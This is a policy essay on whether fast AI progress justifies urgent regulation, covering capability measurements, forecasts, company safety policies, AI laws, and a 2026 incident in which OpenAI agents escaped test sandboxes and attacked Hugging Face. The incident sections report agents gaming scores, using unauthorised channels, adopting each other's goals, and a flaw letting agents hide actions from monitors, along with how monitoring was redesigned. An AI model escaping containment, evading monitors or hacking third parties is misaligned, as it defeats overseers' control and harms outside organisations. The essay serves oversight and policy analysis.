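The programme did leave some questions unanswered. When the first vaccines came out, nobody knew how long protection would last, and regulators accepted vaccines that were awkward to store, since better versions could follow. Like those in 1976, the trials also could not detect very rare side effects. In April 2021, the government paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of unusual blood clots among nearly seven million recipients. It lifted the pause ten days later, after advisers had reviewed the evidence, and added a warning. Officials could pause the vaccine because two others were available, another benefit of having backed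 several.

#### Where the method works

The vaccine makers could also move quickly because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the vaccine. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* recounts that Moderna and the NIH settled on a design two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence, and injected the first volunteer 63 days later. Government funding in 2020 sped up the completion of this long-running work.

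A legislature could also use parallel work. It could pay three teams to draft rival versions of a safety law while an agency trained inspectors, then discard the two weaker drafts. This would waste far less money than an unused vaccine factory. Choosing the best draft would be difficult, because a law can't be tested in a trial of 43,000 people before it takes effect. Money also helps much less when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in the research programmes that Ord describes as having serial depth.

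The operation aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021 and fell well short, but missing that target did far less harm than cutting the trials short to meet it would have done. *Maintaining Warp Speed* credits the operation's central leadership, which let named managers release money quickly, but criticises the operation for being temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19. Once the first vaccines existed, it turned to buying and distributing them and did little to prepare for the next disease.

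## Does the speed of AI progress justify urgent action?

In 1976 and 2020, American health officials were responding to viruses that had already made people ill. Many people who want urgent action on AI mostly fear systems that nobody has built yet, and they judge how much time is left by how fast AI is improving. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable.
2. Some of their new abilities will be dangerous.
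3. Measures that would work now will work less well later, or not at all.
4. Governments and companies should therefore act before the evidence is complete.

Researchers can roughly measure how fast AI capabilities grow and can test for some dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers. But the harm a capability does depends on who uses it and how well other people can defend themselves. Tests of AI systems also can't show whether late action would still work, because that depends on factors such as how long an agency needs to hire inspectors and whether anyone could recall a system once thieves had copied it.

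Two officials can agree about the speed of AI progress and still disagree about whether to act now. In the earlier worked example, a technology has a 0.3 chance of being dangerous and a careful measure costs 20 today. If one official thinks that action in two years would still prevent 40% of the harm, waiting costs 24 on average, so acting now is better. If the other thinks it would prevent 70%, waiting costs 15 on average, so waiting is better. A more accurate measurement of AI progress wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about how much harm later action would prevent.

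### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically take on tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by timing experts on each task and fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from those times. In 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

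Growth then seemed to speed up. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Its older set of tasks had given 109 days, so the choice of tasks alone can noticeably affect the estimate. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a doubling time of four to four and a half months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These figures are becoming less useful because the tests have too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. An online critique, *how to game the metr plot*, objects that in 2025 only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models then were. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company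 could train its models for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that six years of earlier results and similar growth in other data also support the trend.

METR has also examined errors in its estimates of how long people need to complete tasks. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Such errors affect a forecast much less than a mistake about the doubling time does. If horizons double every four months, a 30% cut delays the forecast by only about two months, and a 60% cut delays it by about five.

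### Two years of lawmaking

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law on AI, and the best model has a horizon of one hour when the legislature starts.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | Horizon when the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 290-fold | about 290 hours |

Legislators should expect models that can do a long day's work if progress follows the slowest rate, or about seven weeks' work if it follows the fastest. The definitions and tests in their law would have to suit very different systems.

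A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't mean 64 times as much danger. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours. In two years, models whose horizon doubles every four months would reach that length, but models whose horizon doubles every seven months wouldn't. Both would reach an eight-hour project, and neither would reach a 1,000-hour one. The danger may therefore stay almost flat for years and then rise suddenly, or it may already have risen before the legislature starts work. Defenders can also use better models, for example to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

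A model's horizon on software tasks is also a poor guide to its horizon on other kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to use a computer by looking at the screen. It reports a horizon of about two minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when making coffee in the real world. Dangers that require skilled laboratory work may therefore arrive much later than those that require only code.

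AI can also progress quickly while the current danger remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its models as of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful because it comes before the danger, so both judgements can be right.

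### Whether progress is accelerating

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI. If this speeds up their research, old doubling times will give too much warning.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

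A danger that was four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years away at twice that pace, and about 16 months away at three times that pace. Even within METR's range, it is therefore unclear whether an ordinary law would take effect in time.

The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

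Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable fear, but without the evidence, legislators have to trust METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

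### Success on real work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI can reliably complete only much shorter research tasks than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, finds that the real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

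If real-world ability trailed the benchmarks but grew just as fast, doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months. The essay's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A few months of data from one company can't establish a new trend, but they bear more directly on whether AI can do research than a test with clear right answers does.

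OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI's success rate on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to its research.

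These findings are compatible, because the tasks a model completes half the time can quickly get longer while the model remains unreliable. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) calls 50% success on a six-hour task essentially useless, since a project made of several such tasks will usually fail. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at three such tasks in a row is 12.5%, but someone who can try one task five times and needs only one success has a 97% chance. Unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle to using AI to replace a research team than to using it in an attack where failed attempts have no consequences.

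### Forecasts that keep moving

Forecasters use these measurements to predict when AI will reach particular milestones. The dates below are middle estimates, meaning the forecasters think each milestone is about as likely to come before its date as after it.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding | mid-2028 |
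| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | The same, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | 2027 |
| Experts, June 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | 2028 |
| The public, June 2026 | The same | 2037 |

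The June figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. These dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the forecasts use different milestones. AI could take over research at one company long before it can do nearly every profession's work.

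The panel may also have been too slow to adjust. Experts expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. But according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart already showed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours early in 2026. One more doubling would bring it to eight hours, which the experts didn't expect until 2030.

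Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AI timeline forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026, FutureSearch reports. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of very rapid AI development. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon a fully automated programmer would need.

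In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for the automated researcher to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic. The study implied that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance. They were right to take surprising evidence seriously, but the new date depends heavily on one uncertain study, and they warned that their quick analysis might contain errors.

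Since April, these forecasts have moved by a year or more in less time than legislators usually need to pass a law. A law designed around one date could look too late or too early before it took effect. The spread of forecasts is still a reason to act soon because, as Cotton-Barratt argued, fewer people will have prepared for an early arrival than for a late one.

### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

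Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues most directly that the speed of AI progress justifies urgent action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He fears that governments' recent steps are already at least a year behind.

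In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. Current models do show it, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument for using time well now, but it complicates the claim that safety measures work less well the later they come. If Amodei is right, a year of extra safety research was worth less in 2023 than it is in 2026. He also writes that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. At the time he favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, but he now wants binding rules because he thinks the dangers have become clear. So by his own account, waiting for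 evidence before restricting AI was right for at least two years.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), makes a different argument, that governments will never get the evidence unless they demand it. It recalls that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as independent risk assessments and compulsory incident reports. These would ease the evidence dilemma without governments having to know in advance which danger is the most serious. The argument supports acting early to gather information much more strongly than it supports early restrictions on AI itself.

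### The case against, and the replies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether fast progress in laboratories means fast change in the world. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise their work around it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous are especially slow to adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they prefer resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to drastic restrictions aimed at speculative dangers.

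Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect slow changes in most workplaces. It offers less protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt a model. It also doesn't protect against accidents at the companies that build AI. Amodei describes how, in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task.

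Defenders of resilience can reply that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and that better security would also help against human attackers. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet, though nobody has measured how likely this is. Stronger defences are worth having either way, but they are enough only if people could recover from the worst failure, and the comparison with electricity doesn't show whether they could.

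Other critics agree that AI is moving fast but draw the opposite conclusion about rules. A writer for Lawfare objects that many American bills treat AI as static and uniform, so their definitions may not cover the next models. Amodei has seen a similar problem in his own company's voluntary safety rules. With a fixed list, he writes, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest dangers are left out.

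Drafting laws faster doesn't solve this problem. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold during two years of drafting and eight-fold during one. They may also keep growing during the years that the law has to stay useful. Rapid progress is therefore a stronger reason to let an agency update definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend, than to shorten the drafting.

Advocates of urgency can reply that an agency with such powers doesn't exist yet, and that somebody has to pass the first law. They can also make that law easier to correct by asking for reports and tests first. Officials could still choose the wrong target, because they have to decide which companies must report and what to test, but a useless report usually does less damage than a badly aimed ban.

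People who agree that AI is progressing very fast can still disagree about what would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes barring a much more capable model from helping to develop later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement.

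Lifland's estimate assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027, only weeks after Amodei proposed it. If automated researchers arrive in 2027 and the law takes the usual two years, it will come too late to delay them. If they arrive in the 2040s, legislators could spend several years improving the rule and lose little. *Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay that puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes a later arrival or fails if AI takes longer. A temporary waiting period that an agency could lengthen or drop would come closer to avoiding both faults than a permanent rule written for the models of 2026.

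## AI safety plans and AI laws made under time pressure

AI companies have published plans for handling dangerous models since 2023, and governments have been writing binding rules for generative AI since 2022. It is too early to tell whether most of these measures have reduced the danger, but we can already see how long they took to write, what was changed later, and in a few cases what went wrong.

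### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing a new model's dangers from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work and reported that the tests had also become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week for later models.

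OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. This could explain part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unfair, since a small update needs less testing than a new kind of model. But eight people close to the work complained, so automation had probably not fully replaced what they used to do.

Evaluators and developers have since described similar pressure. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, so the model might do more than the results showed. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and tests, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to fix faults in the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use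 such access to influence its own results.

More computing power can't speed up some safety tests. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. For example, if a trial takes nine months and a company releases a stronger model every three months, the results describe a model that is three releases old.

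An AI company's tests before release may also provide most of the evidence about a model's safety, whereas drug reviewers who hurried to meet a deadline could rely on years of trials in patients. However, nobody seems to have compared AI models that had long tests with models that had short ones, as Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times. There is fairly good evidence that competition has made testing less careful, but the harm this has done is unknown.

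### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model met conditions set in advance, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

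Anthropic described the safeguards for its next generation of models in detail and left those for later generations mostly undefined until it knew more. This was a sensible response to what Ord calls nearsightedness. Anthropic says the detailed part worked. It built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar plans within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such plans.

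The promise to pause didn't last. Anthropic dropped it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Models came close to them, but the tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed one, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.
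- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. The research organisation RAND has called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition". It has argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

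Little of this suggests that Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy too quickly. The company had hoped governments would be ready to act together by the time models became very dangerous, and another six months of drafting wouldn't have made them ready. More time might have produced clearer thresholds, but only if somebody had also developed better tests, and three more years of work haven't fully produced those.

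Competition did more to end the promise than to shape its wording. A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind, which is also when the company is most likely to cut corners. A promise offers little protection if the company abandons it then. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

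Anthropic can reply that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that any model would pass. Instead, it separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These measures give outsiders more information but don't require anyone to stop.

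The policy is also very easy to change. By 8 July 2026 it had reached version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, which helps when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets the company weaken a rule without anyone else's consent. Easy revision is therefore less valuable in a company's plan than in a regulation, where a legislature or a court can object.

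### Whether hurry caused the incidents of 2026

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping the isolated computers meant to contain them. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour. They looked for unintended ways to score well, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted goals from one another. It also describes weaknesses in shared software that let the agents reach the internet. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident a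 failure of alignment, meaning the models didn't act as intended, as much as a failure of security.

OpenAI blames more than a misconfigured test, but it doesn't list hurry among the causes. By contrast, the Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Rushed work can cause a misconfiguration, but people with plenty of time can make the same mistake.

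The reviews of the OpenAI incident were limited in scope. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons, and the company was still separately reviewing how its staff respond to such problems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mainly trying to understand what the agents did and why. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR has said that a full investigation of root causes could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

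Parts of the timeline are consistent with hurry. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared system. Security staff blocked a weakness, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back online. OpenAI didn't connect the agents with the attack until 20 July.

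A slower restart might have given someone time to link the outage to what the team had seen in May. But staff had already had about five weeks to pass the warning to the people in charge, so poor communication explains the failure at least as well as haste does. Cost may have mattered too. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it ran these tests with fewer safeguards to measure what the models could do.

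California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames hurry for the Hugging Face hack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack came from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That reply doesn't settle whether hurry was to blame, because the laboratories share both a difficult technology and a race to release products. Bonta's explanation remains an allegation, though a court may eventually hear evidence about deadlines and staffing that the published reviews don't contain.

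### The pauses and what they fixed

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times after the attack. It also had reason to be cautious because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of models meant for release | The July attack and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
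| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably enough within its instructions | Cancelled; a successor followed nearly two months later |

These pauses came after an attack rather than from an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing its own model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but it too stopped some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its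 riskier training environments for several weeks.

During the first pause, OpenAI put stronger barriers between its models and the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company in a race has a reason to do without it.

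The barriers failed again within weeks, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. But the monitoring worked much better than in July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they got back online.

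The September incident is better evidence that the new monitoring works than OpenAI's own replay of the July attack. In the replay, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from that attack to improve the monitors, so the replay didn't test them on an unfamiliar case. The September breach did, though it was much smaller and doesn't show how the system would cope with hundreds of agents acting together.

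OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It cut off live internet access and had teams of agents attack its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had also attacked its own systems during the two-week pause in the summer, so a longer or more thorough search then might have found some of these flaws earlier.

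Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. OpenAI decided when to pause, what to fix and when the work was good enough to restart, so it was judging its own safeguards while losing ground to competitors with each extra week.

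Good test results for one version of a model guarantee little about the next, as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shows. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra its most aligned model so far. In tests modelled on the July attack, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. It is too early to say whether the delay solved the problem.

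The pauses were short and each covered one company, so they avoided several of the ways Bostrom lists that a pause can backfire, such as becoming permanent or moving the work into secret military projects. They also left rivals free to continue, for the same reasons.

OpenAI now wants to make some of this caution routine. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and accepts that this slows releases. Staff can prepare such a review before a run begins, which should produce more careful decisions than stopping everything after an alarm. But as with Anthropic's promise to pause, OpenAI can change the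 requirement when competition makes it expensive.

### How long the laws took

Legislators dealt with the same technology on much slower schedules. The table shows the time from the first published draft or bill to adoption or, in one case, veto.

| Measure | Time taken | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules (2022) | About 10 months | Still apply, but China added new rules within nine months |
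| EU AI Act (2024) | About 38 months | The EU postponed a large part before it took effect |
| Colorado's AI act (2024) | About 5 weeks | Legislators postponed it before anyone had to comply |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Almost 8 months | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Almost 9 months | Took effect in January 2026 |

The fastest and slowest laws both faced delays before taking full effect, so the time a legislature spends on a law isn't the only thing that matters. The table has too few cases to show whether speed made a difference on average. The laws also cover different subjects, and legislatures may spend longer on more ambitious laws.

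### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators added a chapter on these models. They hoped to finish before the European elections in June 2024, and reached a deal in December 2023 after a final three-day round of talks.

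The new chapter had far less preparation than the rest of the Act. It uses a threshold based on training compute, which can miss other ways of improving a model, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But the drafters allowed the Commission to change the threshold without a new Act, which limited the damage from choosing the number in a hurry.

Lobbying also affected this chapter. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies to protect, opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final text was a compromise that made the duties binding but lets developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. If the chapter turns out to be too weak, this dispute will be at least as likely a cause as the tight schedule.

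The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although the code of practice appeared only about three weeks earlier, more than two months late. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, an older and better prepared part of the Act, were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

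Missing technical standards were a major reason for the postponement. The Act requires companies to manage risks and use suitable data, but it leaves the details to standards that European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025. They missed that deadline, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what to do. The negotiators had set a starting date that gave the standards bodies too little time. Their schedule for passing the Act had little to do with the problem. Lobbying also contributed to the postponement. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies had asked for a two-year delay.

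The general-purpose chapter started on time, but there has been almost no enforcement from which to judge whether it works, because the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers under it only from August 2026. The delay to the high-risk duties may be harmless or harmful, depending on how many people suffer from bad automated decisions in the meantime.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature passed its AI act in May 2024, about five weeks after the bill was introduced. The act required developers and users of AI to take care that it didn't discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026.

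This act is the best example among these laws of a hurried text causing trouble. The official who signed it thought it was unfinished, and businesses complained that they couldn't tell which systems it covered or what they had to do. But its delayed start, much like the "holding tank" that Cohen and colleagues suggest for drugs approved in a rush, gave legislators almost two years to correct the text.

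Colorado legislators made poor use of the time they had to revise the state's AI act. An attempt to amend it failed in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they could agree only to delay its start to June 2026. By then they had had 15 months, so a lack of time no longer explained the deadlock. They disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them, and each group lobbied for the other to bear more of it. Five more months of drafting in 2024 might have exposed this conflict sooner without resolving it.

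California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans, pay for outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Large AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academic experts for advice.

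SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who disclose dangers, but it has no general requirement for outside audits or for a way to shut models down. The extra year brought expert advice and reduced the companies' opposition, but it is hard to tell how much the law was narrowed because the experts had found a better approach and how much because the companies had got their way. The extra year made the result worse if SB 1047's stricter duties would have prevented a serious accident, and better if they would mostly have produced paperwork, as Amodei says of the laws people were drafting at the time.

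The attorney general's case against OpenAI includes claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News. Both kinds of claim are much older than modern AI. General laws like these don't become outdated when a model changes, because they don't define AI. But they are usually enforced only after something has gone wrong, and a company can't easily tell in advance what they require.

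### China's early rules and the use of existing powers

China published its rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules required companies to label synthetic content and tell users about it. In *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, Neuillé (2025) calls them a striking example of how quickly an AI rule can become obsolete. In 2023, China adopted new rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August.

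Haste probably doesn't explain the failure. Chinese officials spent ten months finishing the draft they had published in January 2022, and another month would have let them see ChatGPT but not how people would use it. Neuillé also overstates the failure. The 2022 definition already covered programs that generate text, and the labelling duty remained useful enough for China to issue more detailed labelling rules in 2025. More people then began using the technology, which led to a wider range of problems. The officials had started early, covered the part they understood and added to it later, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

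The 2023 rules were quicker. Officials published a draft in April, dropped some of its strictest demands after companies and academics objected, and had the rules in force four months after the draft. This fast schedule still left time for at least one useful round of comments. The changes alone don't show whether the objectors had pointed out real mistakes or were protecting their own interests.

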